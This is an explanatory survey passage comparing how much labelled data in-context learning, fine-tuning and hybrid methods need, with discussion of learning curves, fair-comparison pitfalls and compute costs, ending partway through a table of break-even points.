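# How much data language models need for in-context learning, fine-tuning and hybrids of the two

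## The three ways of adapting a model and how their data needs are measured

In-context learning and fine-tuning are the two standard ways of adapting a pretrained language model to a task with labelled examples, meaning inputs paired with their correct outputs. In-context learning (ICL) puts the examples in the model's input text, while fine-tuning uses them to change the model itself. Developers often have a few dozen or a few hundred labelled examples and would have to pay for more, so it matters which method makes better use of the examples they have, and whether that changes with more examples.

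A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. Those probabilities depend on the network's millions or billions of weights. During pretraining, a developer repeatedly adjusts the weights on a very large body of text so that the token that actually comes next becomes more probable. Here, θ denotes the weights at the end of pretraining, and p_θ(y | x) denotes the probability that the model gives to output y after the text x. If y is several tokens long, p_θ(y | x) is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given x and the tokens of y before it.

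### One task, three methods

Sorting a bank's customer messages by what the customer wants is a convenient small task. *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues, 2020) introduced Banking77, a set of 13,083 such messages, each with one of 77 labels. "Could you assist me in finding my lost card?" is labelled *card lost*. "I found my lost card. Am I still able to use it?" shares its key words with the first message but is labelled *link to existing card*. Top-ups that failed and top-ups that were reversed after going through also have separate labels. A model therefore needs to learn how this particular bank separates its categories, and the labelled examples provide that information.

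Suppose the bank has some labelled messages (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, and a new message x comes in.

With ICL, the prompt lists some of the old messages, each followed by its label, and then gives the new message with the label left blank. The model continues the text, and the continuation is the answer. The weights stay at θ throughout:

p_θ(y | x₁, y₁, …, x_k, y_k, x)

Fine-tuning starts from a loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct labels low probability:

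L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

The sum runs over the labelled messages. A training program computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change of the weights raises L fastest, and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. The learning rate sets how far. After many such steps the weights are θ′, and the prompt no longer needs any examples in it:

p_θ′(y | x)

In practice, people stop training after a set number of passes over the data, because pushing the loss L as low as it will go on thirty messages would probably make the model memorise them.

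A hybrid does both. It updates the weights on the task's examples and also puts examples in the prompt:

p_θ′(y | x₁, y₁, …, x_k, y_k, x)

*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) tests a hybrid in which each training sequence is a prompt containing several labelled examples, and the new input follows a similar list at test time. The hybrid's θ′ therefore generally differs from the θ′ of ordinary fine-tuning, even if both come from the same messages. Training on lists of examples gives the model practice at using such lists for this one task.

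Banking77 is no longer a hard task for a large model. In *RuleChef* (2026), direct prompting of Kimi-K2, a large Chinese model, gave over 98% accuracy on 200 test messages covering 25 of the 77 labels. When accuracy is that high, more examples can barely improve it under any method, so a comparison may find no difference between two methods for that reason alone.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

"Fine-tuning" covers two common procedures. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. For GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights that OpenAI described in 2020, this means storing another 175 billion numbers for each task. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper procedure, low-rank adaptation. Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices. LoRA leaves such a matrix W₀ as it is and adds a correction to it:

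W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and d columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. The rank r is small, often below ten, and training changes only A and B. With GPT-3's d of 12,288 and a rank of 4, W₀ has about 151 million entries, while A and B together have about 98,000. B starts as all zeros, so at the first step the model behaves exactly as it did before. After training, an engineer can add BA to W₀, and the adapted model runs at the same speed as the original.

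It would be natural to expect LoRA to give up some accuracy in return. Hu and colleagues mostly found that it did not. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on MNLI, a large dataset in which the model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither:

| Training examples | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60.2% | 63.8% |
| 1,000 | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| 10,000 | 88.9% | 89.2% |
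| 392,000 | 89.5% | 91.7% |

Bornschein and colleagues found a similar result with Gemma-2 9B, an open Google model, on 23 reasoning tasks. With 30 examples per task, LoRA averaged 59.1% and full fine-tuning 52.8%. With about 150 examples, they were nearly level at 70.2% and 69.7%. The result does not hold everywhere. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) adapted Llama-2 7B to several classification tasks. On most of them, LoRA never overtook long prompts, however many examples it had. Full fine-tuning on far more examples than a prompt could hold usually scored highest. How much data fine-tuning needs therefore depends on which kind is used.

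### Examples available and examples shown

"Number of examples" can mean either the number of labelled examples available for the task (n) or the number that appear in a single prompt (k).

For ordinary fine-tuning only n matters, because any number of labelled examples can enter the loss. ICL has an upper limit, because its examples must fit in the model's context window, the number of tokens it can accept at once. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) found in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* that 32 examples from RTE, a small dataset of sentence pairs, already exceeded the 2,048-token window of the OPT models they used.

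Bank messages are shorter. Bertsch and colleagues count about 27 tokens per Banking77 example, including its label and formatting. A 2,048-token window holds about 74 examples, fewer than one for each of the 77 labels. A window of 80,000 tokens, the longest they used with Llama-2, holds roughly 2,900. All 10,003 training messages would need about 274,000 tokens.

If all the labelled examples fit in the prompt, k can equal n. Otherwise, someone has to choose which to include. Choosing at random effectively throws the rest away. Retrieval picks the k examples most similar to each new message, so a ten-example prompt may depend on ten thousand labelled examples. This makes a chart with k on its horizontal axis unfair to fine-tuning. In a hybrid, k can stay small with little loss, because the examples left out of the prompt have still contributed to the weights.

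### Learning curves

A learning curve plots test performance against n. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, give the formal definition. Draw a training set Sₙ of n examples at random from the task. A method A turns it into a predictor A(Sₙ), and that predictor has some expected error R on new inputs. The learning curve is the average of this error over all the training sets one might have drawn:

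R̄ₙ(A) = E[R(A(Sₙ))]

The definition covers both fine-tuning, where A is a training run, and ICL, where A consists of pasting Sₙ into a prompt. It averages over draws because a curve from a single draw can be far from the true one. With ten examples, one draw may include the confusing cases and another may miss them all.

Casanueva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-Large, a 340-million-weight model that encodes text and does not generate it, on three amounts of Banking77 data. Accuracy was 83.4% with 10 examples per label (770 in all), 90.0% with 30 per label (2,310), and 93.7% with the full training set. Tripling the data raised accuracy by 6.6 points, and a further fourfold increase raised it by 3.6.

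The plateau of a curve is the part where further examples bring little or no gain. What counts as little is a matter of judgement and depends partly on how the chart is drawn. Viering and Loog recommend considering logarithmic axes, on which each equal step multiplies n by the same factor, because a linear axis can hide small but real gains. Fine-tuning also plateaus: in the GPT-3 figures above, full fine-tuning gained 25.6 points between 100 and 1,000 examples, and then only 0.6 points from the last 382,000. Both curves eventually flatten, so if fine-tuning "keeps improving" where prompting "levels off", the two differ in how many examples they take to reach a plateau and in their accuracy there.

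The vertical gap between two learning curves is the difference in accuracy at the same n. It is useful to someone who has a fixed set of examples and wants the best model from it. The horizontal gap is the difference in the number of examples the two methods need to reach the same accuracy. This is the more useful measure when a system has to meet a certain standard and somebody is paying for labels.

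The horizontal gap needs one more definition. Joo and Klabjan (2025), in *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, write N(r) for a method's sample complexity at target r, which is the smallest number of examples that brings its expected error down to r or below:

N(r) = min{n : R̄ₙ ≤ r}

They then divide one method's N(r) by that of the best method in the comparison. A ratio of 2 means the method needs twice as many examples to reach the same result. In their artificial regression tasks, ICL had a ratio close to 1 for easy targets and often around 1.5 for demanding ones, so even there a single figure for its efficiency would be wrong for some targets.

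Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, average the horizontal gap instead. They take the band of accuracies that both curves reach, compute the area between the curves inside it, and divide by the band's height, which gives a number of examples. They compared fine-tuning with and without a written task pattern around each input, and on MNLI the pattern was worth about 3,500 examples. The measure would also work for comparing ICL with fine-tuning, but it leaves out any accuracy that only one of the methods can reach.

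The break-even point is the value of n at which two curves cross. *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification* (2024) uses the term for the number of labels that a small specialised model needs to match a large general one. The average across eight tasks was about 100 labels, or two to three times that after allowing for variation between runs. This figure depends on the models compared as much as on the two methods.

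### An invented example

The following two curves are made up, and no experiment produced them. Suppose that on some task the error rates are

ICL: 0.20 + 0.30 n^(−0.5)

Fine-tuning: 0.05 + 0.90 n^(−0.35)

The first number in each formula is the error that remains however large n gets, and the second term is the error that examples can remove. Viering and Loog describe this shape, a power law with a non-zero final error, as one of the common forms for fitting real curves. In these formulas, prompting has a lower error than fine-tuning when n is small but a higher one when n is large.

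| n | ICL error | Fine-tuning error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.5% | 45.2% |
| 36 | 25.0% | 30.7% |
| 100 | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| 533 | 21.3% | 15.0% |
| 10,000 | 20.3% | 8.6% |

The break-even point is at about n = 100. Prompting does better below it, by nearly 16 points at n = 10, and fine-tuning does better above it, by a margin that keeps widening as n grows.

Which method needs fewer examples, as measured by N(r), depends on the target error. For an error of 25%, ICL needs 36 examples and fine-tuning needs about 74. For 22%, ICL needs 225 and fine-tuning needs 117. For 15%, fine-tuning needs about 533, and ICL cannot reach the target with any number of examples because its error cannot fall below 20%.

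So we can't say which method is more sample-efficient without specifying a target. For the same reason, summarizing a learning curve in one number is risky. The area under the curve, a popular summary, averages performance over a range of sample sizes. Viering and Loog point out that it cannot show whether two curves cross. It also treats every sample size in the range as equally likely, which is an odd assumption for a bank that has 200 labelled messages.

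### Where the question came from

Before 2020, adapting a language model meant fine-tuning it, typically on thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples per task. Earlier attempts to use examples in the prompt instead had done far worse. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3 and tested it without updating its weights, using as many examples as fit in its context window, usually between 10 and 100. The paper's "in-context learning curves", which plot accuracy against the number of examples in the prompt, were steeper for larger models.

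GPT-3's results on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tasks, made prompting look like a rival to fine-tuning. With 32 examples per task, GPT-3 scored 71.8, while a BERT-Large fine-tuned on about 125,000 examples scored 69.0. In a separate run over different prompt sizes, GPT-3 needed fewer than eight examples per task to pass BERT-Large. That is an enormous horizontal gap, but GPT-3 had roughly 500 times as many weights as BERT-Large, so the gap reflects differences between the models as well as the methods. The best fine-tuned system of the time scored 89.0. Brown and colleagues did not fine-tune GPT-3, because they were interested in what it could do without training for each task, but they called fine-tuning it a promising direction for future work.

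Hu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 a year later. On MNLI, where guessing gives 33.3%, the model scored 40.6% with six examples in its prompt and 89.5% after full fine-tuning on 392,000 examples. This time both methods used the same model, but the amounts of data were very different. The comparison shows that fine-tuning could improve GPT-3's score much more than a short prompt did, but not which method would have done better with 50 examples each.

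Work like this led to a view that many later papers start from. Bornschein and colleagues give the usual version, which is that prompting does well with a few examples but often plateaus as more become available, while fine-tuning makes good use of large datasets but may do worse when examples are scarce. On this view, real curves should look something like the invented pair and cross somewhere.

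The first half of that view rests partly on the short context windows of older models. GPT-3's SuperGLUE score was still rising at 32 examples per task, where testing stopped because more would not reliably fit in the window, so the result doesn't show where the gains level off. When Bertsch and colleagues repeated the exercise with longer windows, accuracy on several tasks with many labels, including Banking77, kept rising past a thousand examples in the prompt.

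## What a fair comparison has to hold constant

An experimenter who compares prompting with fine-tuning makes many small decisions that have little to do with either method, such as how to pick a learning rate or how to order the examples in the prompt. Some of these shift a learning curve by five points or more. In the invented example above, the curves cross at about 100 examples. Adding five points to the fine-tuning error throughout would move the crossing to about 350 examples, and subtracting five would move it to about 40. An unnoticed handicap of this size can therefore change the practical advice. The most visible mismatch is comparing a large prompted model with a small fine-tuned one, but the problems below can arise even when both methods start from identical weights.

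### Labels spent on choosing settings

Prompting requires choosing a wording and a number of examples, and fine-tuning requires choosing a learning rate and a stopping point. If the experimenter makes these choices by testing each option on a large validation set, the labels in that set contribute to the result, but n does not include them.

In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) used the name "tuned few-shot learning" for methods where some decisions rely on additional examples. In true few-shot learning, every decision has to be based on the same few examples that the method learns from. They measured how much of the reported success of few-shot methods remained under this stricter rule.

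Perez and colleagues ran their main test on LAMA, a benchmark in which a model completes facts such as "The birthplace of Dante was". Each of 41 types of fact had about twelve candidate wordings, and the prompt held five examples. They tried two ways of choosing a wording using only those five examples. Cross-validation holds out each example in turn and measures how probable the model considers the correct answer given the other four. Minimum description length (MDL) measures the same probability for each example given only the ones before it. They averaged both scores over all 120 orderings of the five examples.

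Neither method of choosing a prompt wording worked well. Across nine models, from 82 million weights up to GPT-3's 175 billion, the chosen wordings scored 5 to 7 points below the wording that did best on held-out data. With the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best wording 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random pick. The selected wording had roughly a 27% chance of scoring about 13 points worse than an average one. Going from five examples to forty did not clearly help in the smaller models tested.

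Fine-tuning had the same problem. ADAPET, then the leading few-shot method on SuperGLUE, fine-tunes a model on 32 examples per task. Perez and colleagues varied its stopping point and one other training setting, for 16 combinations in all. The best combination, picked on validation data, averaged 77.2. A random combination averaged 73.9, while those chosen by cross-validation and MDL averaged 73.0 and 73.4. Using the 32 labels to choose the settings was therefore no better than choosing at random, and without the validation data ADAPET scored below the older methods it had seemed to beat.

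Uncounted validation labels therefore inflate the results of both methods, and a comparison favours whichever one the experimenter tuned more. Perez and colleagues recommend counting validation examples in n. A run with 32 training examples and 500 validation examples is then a 532-example run, and should be compared with a model trained on all 532. They also advise against borrowing settings that somebody else tuned on the same benchmark, since those settings also depend on uncounted labels. Newer models may well be less sensitive to wording than GPT-3 was, but the counting rule still applies to them.

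In *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts*, Schick and Schütze (2021) argued that the pessimism was overdone. Their method, PET, fine-tunes a separate model for each of many wordings, uses the models together to label unlabelled texts, and trains a final classifier on the result. On three classification tasks with 10 or 100 labelled examples, the final classifier beat even the best single wording out of 23. PET is a good way to avoid having to choose a wording, but it also needs 1,000 unlabelled texts per task. That is realistic for a bank, which has plenty of unlabelled messages. But a prompting baseline that gets only the labelled examples has less data, so a fair experiment would have to find some use for the unlabelled texts there too.

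### Predict, score, then train

Bornschein and colleagues use a procedure that needs no validation set, prequential evaluation. The name is short for "predictive sequential". For a bank with 150 labelled messages, it goes like this:

1. Fix one combination of settings, say a learning rate of 0.0002 and ten training steps per message. Shuffle the messages and start from the pretrained weights.
2. Have the model predict the label of the next message. It has never trained on this message, so the prediction is a genuine test. Record the score.
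3. Now train on that message, taking the chosen number of gradient steps on the data seen so far.
4. Go back to step 2 until the messages run out, then average the 150 scores.

For the hybrid, the prompts in steps 2 and 3 also contain a few earlier messages with their labels. Bornschein and colleagues run the whole loop for 15 combinations (three learning rates and five amounts of training) and keep the one with the highest average. The final weights from that run were trained on all 150 messages, so the bank can use them straight away. Ten-fold cross-validation would need ten training runs for each combination, or 150 runs in total, plus one more to produce the final model.

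The justification comes from the chain rule of probability. If the score is the log-probability of the correct label, the sum over the sequence is

log p(y₁, …, y_N | x₁, …, x_N) = Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all earlier examples)

A high total means the model predicted well throughout, on early examples as well as late ones. Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, prove that, for examples in random order, the expected score on example j equals the learning curve at j − 1 examples, so the expected total is the area under the learning curve. The weakness of this method is that curves cross, so the settings with the best total may not be the best at n = 150. For example, a high learning rate might give better predictions on the first thirty messages but worse ones on the last thirty. Chlon and Huang suggest comparing the terms near the size of interest, averaged over several orderings.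 Bornschein and colleagues select on the full average, but they take their headline accuracies on Big-Bench Hard, a set of 23 reasoning tasks, from 100 separate test examples per task.

They also measured how much the selection matters by using a single combination of settings for all 23 tasks instead of choosing settings for each task. The table shows how many points accuracy fell as a result.

| Gemma-2 model | Fine-tuning, 30 examples | Fine-tuning, about 150 | Hybrid, 30 examples | Hybrid, about 150 |
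|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 1.7 | 4.4 | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| 9B | 2.9 | 9.5 | −0.3 | 1.0 |
| 27B | 2.2 | 5.9 | −0.3 | 2.7 |

The accuracies behind these differences are uncertain by about two points each, so the differences in the 30-example columns are barely distinguishable from noise. Perez and colleagues similarly found, using MDL, which is much the same procedure, that thirty labels provide little information about which settings are best. At 150 examples, the choice of settings matters a good deal for fine-tuning and much less for the hybrid. A study that uses one learning rate for every task will probably make fine-tuning look worse than it is, while prompting is unaffected because it has no learning rate.

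The 9.5-point gap may understate the loss from using one global combination of settings, because Bornschein and colleagues chose the combination with the best average score on the test sets. A guess made without test data could only do as well or worse. But part of the loss comes from feeding in the examples one by one. With one global combination, the 9B model scored 60.2% when trained sequentially and 68.1% when trained in the ordinary way, with batches drawn freely from all 150 examples. That closes most of the gap to the 69.7% from per-task selection. So the ablation is good evidence that sequential fine-tuning needs tuning for each task, and weaker evidence about fine-tuning in general.

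In the same experiments, Bornschein and colleagues report prompting's results at the best of seven prompt sizes. This favors prompting, so fine-tuning's wins over it there are a little more convincing.

### What a retriever searches

Results from Bertsch and colleagues give an idea of how much retrieval gains from labelled examples that are searched but not shown in the prompt. Their main retriever, BM25, ranks the training messages by the words they share with the new message. On Banking77, with Llama-2's original 4,000-token window, accuracy was 56.4% with randomly chosen examples and 93.2% with retrieved ones. The window holds about 150 examples, so a chart of accuracy against k, the number of examples in the prompt, would make retrieval seem to reach 93% from 150 labels or fewer, even though BM25 also searched labelled examples outside the prompt.

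But the retriever had 10,003 labelled messages to search. When Casanueva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-Large on all of those messages, it scored 93.7%. The comparison is loose because the models differ and Bertsch and colleagues tested on a sample of only 250 messages. Still, it suggests that retrieval used ten thousand labels about as well as fine-tuning did. That is a respectable result, but very different from reaching 93% with 150 labels.

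A comparison favours prompting when the retriever can search more examples than the fine-tuning run receives, and the bias is greatest for short prompts. On Banking77, retrieval beat random choice by 51.5 points with one example in the prompt, but by only 4.9 points with 1,500. The experimenter can remove this bias by drawing n examples, giving all of them to the fine-tuning run, and letting the retriever search only those n.

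### Stopping too soon

*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons disagree partly because some stopped training early. Among the studies that favoured prompting, it cites one that fine-tuned for a single epoch (one pass over the training data) and another that fine-tuned for two to five.

An epoch is a misleading unit of training when n is small. With 32 examples in batches of 16, one epoch is two gradient steps, which hardly change a model at the usual learning rates. ADAPET takes up to 1,000 steps on its 32 examples. Le Scao and Rush never took fewer than 250 steps, which meant more than a hundred epochs for their smallest training sets. A study that fixes the number of epochs and varies n also varies the number of steps. Its fine-tuning curve will be too low at small n and will rise partly because larger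 training sets get more steps.

Ghosh and colleagues train for 50 epochs, then compare fine-tuning at its best epoch with prompting at its best number of example repetitions. This treats the two methods evenly, but a user with 32 labels could not reliably find the best setting for either.

Schick and Schütze detect failed fine-tuning runs without any extra labels. After fine-tuning on up to 100 examples, a model usually predicts all of them correctly, so a run that gets fewer than half of them right has failed. They restart such runs with a new random seed, and do the same when a model gives every input the same label.

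Even careful studies can test too narrow a range of settings. Bornschein and colleagues tried 1, 2, 5, 10 and 15 epochs, and the best overall setting for ordinary fine-tuning was 15 for all three model sizes. Because 15 was the most they tried, more epochs might have been better still. The best setting for the hybrid was 10 epochs in two of the three sizes, so longer training would more likely have helped ordinary fine-tuning than the hybrid.

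### A new output layer

There are two common ways to get a label out of a fine-tuned model. One is to remove the part that predicts words and attach a classification head, a new matrix W with one row per label:

p(label c | x) = softmax(W h(x))_c

Here h(x) is the list of numbers the model uses to represent the text, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The entries of W usually start out random. With the 77 bank labels and a representation of 1,024 numbers, W has about 79,000 weights that haven't been pretrained. The other way to fine-tune is to keep the word-predicting part and have the model produce the label as text, which is also how prompting gets its answers. When prompting is compared with head-based fine-tuning, some of the fine-tuning examples are needed to teach the model what the outputs mean.

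Le Scao and Rush measured this handicap in training examples. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a 355-million-weight model that fills in blanks, once with a head and once with the word-based method. The head version received plain text, while the word-based version received the same text wrapped in a pattern. A yes-or-no question about a passage, for instance, began with "Based on the previous passage" and ended with a blank, where "Yes" counted as true and "No" as false. Training sets ranged from 10 examples to the full dataset, with four runs at each size and 1,892 runs in total.

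They then averaged the horizontal gap between the two curves, as described earlier. If the two versions need n_head(a) and n_word(a) examples to reach accuracy a, and both curves cover the band from a₁ to a₂, the average advantage is

1/(a₂ − a₁) × ∫ [n_head(a) − n_word(a)] da

They recomputed the answer 16 times, each time leaving out one of the four head runs and one of the four word runs, to see how much chance affected it. The table gives the results for the six tasks on which they also ran a control that replaced the label words with random first names. For example, the model might have to answer with one person's name for "Yes" and another's for "No".

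| Task | Words instead of a head | Part that survives with random names | Part due to meaningful words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (inference) | 3,506 | 3,355 | 150 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 752 | 453 | 299 |
| MultiRC (questions about a passage) | 384 | 309 | 74 |
| RTE (inference) | 282 | −122 | 404 |
| CB (inference) | 90 | 12 | 78 |
| WiC (word senses) | −424 | −70 | −354 |

On RTE and CB, the advantage comes from the meaning of the label words, as one would expect if the head's difficulty is learning the labels from scratch. On MNLI, almost all of the advantage remains when the labels are meaningless names, so the written pattern and the pretrained output layer must account for it. With thousands of examples, the model can learn which name stands for which answer. On WiC, where the model decides whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, the advantage was reversed.

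The averages call for some caution. A learning curve is nearly flat at the top, so a small difference in accuracy there corresponds to a very large difference in the number of examples, and the highest accuracies in the band probably account for much of the 3,506 for MNLI. The 384 for MultiRC is a rough lower bound, because the head never did better there than always giving the most common answer. Even so, a few hundred examples is a lot in this debate, because the average break-even point in *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification* was about 100 labels.

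Bertsch and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 with a classification head, filling each row of W with the pretrained output weights for the first token of the label. That's better than starting from random numbers, but several Banking77 labels begin with "top up", so their rows presumably started out identical. Fine-tuning did worst on the datasets with the most labels. On Clinic-150, which has 151 labels, it never beat prompting at the same number of examples. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that the classifier needed more data there, so some of prompting's lead may come from the choice of output layer.

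The simplest fix is to fine-tune the model to write the label as text, as Bornschein and colleagues do. A smaller correction is due in prompting's favour. A head can only output valid labels, whereas a prompted model with few examples may write something that is not a label at all. Bertsch and colleagues dealt with this by restricting the prompted model to the valid labels. (Tasks scored by probabilities instead of labels raise further problems of comparability, as does test material that was in the pretraining data.)

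### Chance

The order of the examples in a prompt can affect a model's accuracy. *Order Matters* (2025) cites earlier work in which GPT-3's accuracy moved by tens of points when only the order changed, and other studies in which order mattered about as much as the choice of examples.

Schoch and Ji (2025), in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, tested eight models of up to 13 billion weights on eight datasets. For each combination of model and dataset, they drew five sets of 20 examples, shuffled each set 20 times, and measured accuracy after every added example. Averaged over the shuffles, accuracy rose for about eight examples and then flattened, as earlier studies had reported. In individual shuffles, however, accuracy was still jumping up and down at 20 examples, and the best prompt could be of any length. Some single examples made the model less accurate than it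 was with no examples.

A plateau in a curve averaged over runs shows that prompting levels off on average, but the curves for individual runs are jagged, and a user who writes one prompt gets results from only one of them. A flat stretch or a dip in a single run is not evidence of a plateau.

The order of examples matters less in long prompts. Bertsch and colleagues found that reshuffling 1,000 examples changed fewer than half as many predictions as reshuffling ten. The exception is sorting by label, which lowered the score by 25.7 points with 1,169 Clinic-150 examples in the prompt. A dataset stored in label order could easily cause this drop by accident, and it would look like a failure of many-shot prompting.

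Fine-tuning results also depend on chance. The random seed determines the starting values of any new weights, the order of the training batches, and which parts of the network dropout (a common safeguard against memorising) switches off at each step. On small datasets an unlucky seed can make a run fail, which is why Schick and Schütze check for failures.

Comparing two methods on a single run each can mislead. Suppose the methods are equally good and each one's accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of five points. Their accuracies on a single run each will differ by more than five points 48% of the time. If each method is run 20 times, the averages will differ by that much about 0.2% of the time.

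Repeated runs only measure the effects of what they vary. Changing the training seed while keeping the same 32 examples doesn't show how much the result depends on which 32 were drawn. *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification* has one of the more complete designs. Each repeat changes the data split, the choice of labelled examples, the initial weights, the training order, the dropout and the choice of examples in the prompt, with 100 repeats for fine-tuning and 20 for the other methods. The repeats use the same seeds for every model, so the methods are compared on the same easy and hard draws.

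The way runs are summarised also affects the comparison. Le Scao and Rush plotted the best of four runs at each training set size, and carried that score forward if a larger set did worse. The best of four runs is on average about one standard deviation above the mean, so this adds about five points to the score of a method with a standard deviation of five points, but only about one point if the standard deviation is one. Reporting the best run therefore favours the noisier method. It is also another use of hidden labels, because identifying the best run requires labelled data.

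The test set adds noise too. With 250 test messages and an accuracy near 88%, the standard error is about two points. Chlon and Huang's test draws held-out queries until one method can be declared better with at most a 5% chance of being wrong. They used it to compare TabPFN, a model that reads rows of a table as context, with decision trees trained on the same 128 rows. The test needed between 151 and 1,390 labelled queries, which is more than the number of labelled rows either method had learned from.

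### Paying once or paying per query

Fine-tuning takes a lot of compute before the first query and little afterwards, while a long prompt adds compute to every query. Ghosh and colleagues give this as their reason for equalising data but not compute. There is no neutral way to weigh upfront compute against compute per query, because the balance depends on how many queries the system will answer, but one can calculate the totals for any given number of queries.

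*Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (2026) reports how much computation Llama-3.1 8B, an open Meta model, used on school maths problems. With no examples, the model processed 197 tokens per problem (69 in the prompt and 128 generated) and used 3,180 GFLOPs, or billions of arithmetic operations. That is 16.1 GFLOPs per token, about two operations for each of its eight billion weights. Adding eight worked examples made the prompt 1,533 tokens longer and raised the total to 29,350 GFLOPs. With caching, the total was 3,340 GFLOPs.

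Caching works because the model computes a set of intermediate numbers for every token, and processing later tokens requires only those numbers from the earlier ones. If every query starts with the same examples, a server can compute their numbers once and keep them. The only computation the examples then add to each query is attention, which links each new token to all the earlier ones. In the measurements above, attention to the cached examples took 160 GFLOPs for 197 tokens, or about 0.00053 GFLOPs per pair of tokens.

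Now take 1,000 labelled bank messages of 25 tokens each, so 25,000 tokens, and suppose that a new message and its answer take 30 tokens. For the same model, these rates give:

| Method | Before the first query (GFLOPs) | Each query (GFLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, no examples in the prompt | 18,100,000 | 480 |
| 1,000 examples, no caching | 0 | 569,000 |
| 1,000 examples, cached | 569,000 | 880 |
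| 10 retrieved examples, no caching | 0 | 4,500 |

The fine-tuning figure assumes 15 epochs and the usual rule of thumb that a training step takes three times as much compute as a prediction. Without caching, the long prompt takes nearly 1,200 times as much compute per query as the fine-tuned model, and fine-tuning breaks even on total compute after 32 queries. With caching, the long prompt takes less than twice as much per query, and fine-tuning breaks even after about 44,000 queries. If the bank first tries 15 combinations of settings, as Bornschein and colleagues did, it makes 99 passes over the data instead of 15, and the break-even points rise to about 210 queries without caching and 300,000 with it.

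In the last row, a ten-example prompt takes five times as much compute to process as a cached prompt of a thousand examples, because retrieval changes the prompt for every query and leaves little to reuse. *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2025) makes the same point about long prompts: compute per query grows in proportion to the number of cached tokens if the examples stay fixed, but quadratically, because of attention, if retrieval replaces them each time. *ReasonCACHE* (2026), which replaces long prompts with a short trained prefix, likewise gives the compute for reading a prompt of S tokens as growing with S². For this model, the quadratic part exceeds the part that grows in proportion to prompt length only at around 60,000 tokens.

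A fair comparison has to count memory and storage as well as arithmetic. At the measured rate of about 0.12 megabytes per token, the cache for 25,000 tokens takes up 3.1 gigabytes of memory, and the server has to read all of it for every token it generates. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) points out that hosted services often delete caches after a short time or charge for keeping them. Fine-tuning also uses resources after training, because a company with fifty tasks may have to keep fifty adapted models available where a single general model with fifty prompts would do.

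Prices can also be far out of proportion to operation counts. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reports that cached tokens cost half as much as uncached ones for GPT-4o mini and a quarter as much for Gemini 2 Flash, both older hosted models. At GPT-4o mini's listed rate of $0.15 per million input tokens, a thousand bank queries with the long prompt would cost about $3.76 without caching and $1.88 with it. Without the examples, the same queries would cost less than a cent, before any surcharge for a fine-tuned model.

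## Prompted large models against fine-tuned smaller ones

A bank with a few hundred labelled messages usually chooses between prompting a large general model that another company hosts and fine-tuning a small model of its own, rather than between prompting and fine-tuning the same model. Most published break-even points come from comparisons of this kind. They suit the bank well because it can pick a system without knowing which part of it made the difference.

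They are much less informative about sample efficiency. If S is the small model and L the large one, the measured difference is a sum:

S fine-tuned − L prompted = (S fine-tuned − S prompted) + (S prompted − L prompted)

The first bracket compares the methods and the second compares the models, but the experiment measures only their sum. When a company releases a better L, the break-even point moves to a higher n, even though S still needs the same number of fine-tuning examples to reach any given accuracy. BERT and its relatives can't do ICL in the usual way, so the ICL term needed to separate the two brackets isn't available for them.

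### Eight models on eight datasets

*Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, by Pecher, Srba and Bielikova, is one of the most thorough comparisons of this type. The small models were the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa, fine-tuned with a classification head. The general models were Flan-T5 base, Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B, LLaMA-2 13B, LLaMA-3 8B and GPT-4o mini, which the paper calls GPT-4.

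Four of the datasets have two classes: SST2 (whether a sentence is positive), MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same), CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage). The others are AG News and DBPedia (topics), TREC (types of question) and SNIPS (requests to a voice assistant). Training sets ranged from one labelled example per class to the full dataset. Pecher and colleagues ran GPT-4o mini ten times instead of the usual 20 because of its price.

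They report two break-even points. At the first, fine-tuning has the higher average score. The second allows for variance, and requires

mean(fine-tuning) − SD(fine-tuning) > mean(prompting) + SD(prompting)

SD is the standard deviation between single runs, so more repeats would not shrink it. The condition concerns the result one developer is likely to get with one training set and one prompt. If the two scores vary independently and roughly normally, a fine-tuned model that only just meets the condition still loses between 8% and 16% of the time.

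The table gives the number of labels at which the best fine-tuned model overtakes the best prompted one.

| Dataset | Classes | Prompt without examples, on average | ICL, on average | ICL, allowing for variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 2 | 350 | 9,000 | 20,000 |
| MRPC | 2 | 350 | 375 | 700 |
| CoLA | 2 | 350 | 500 | never |
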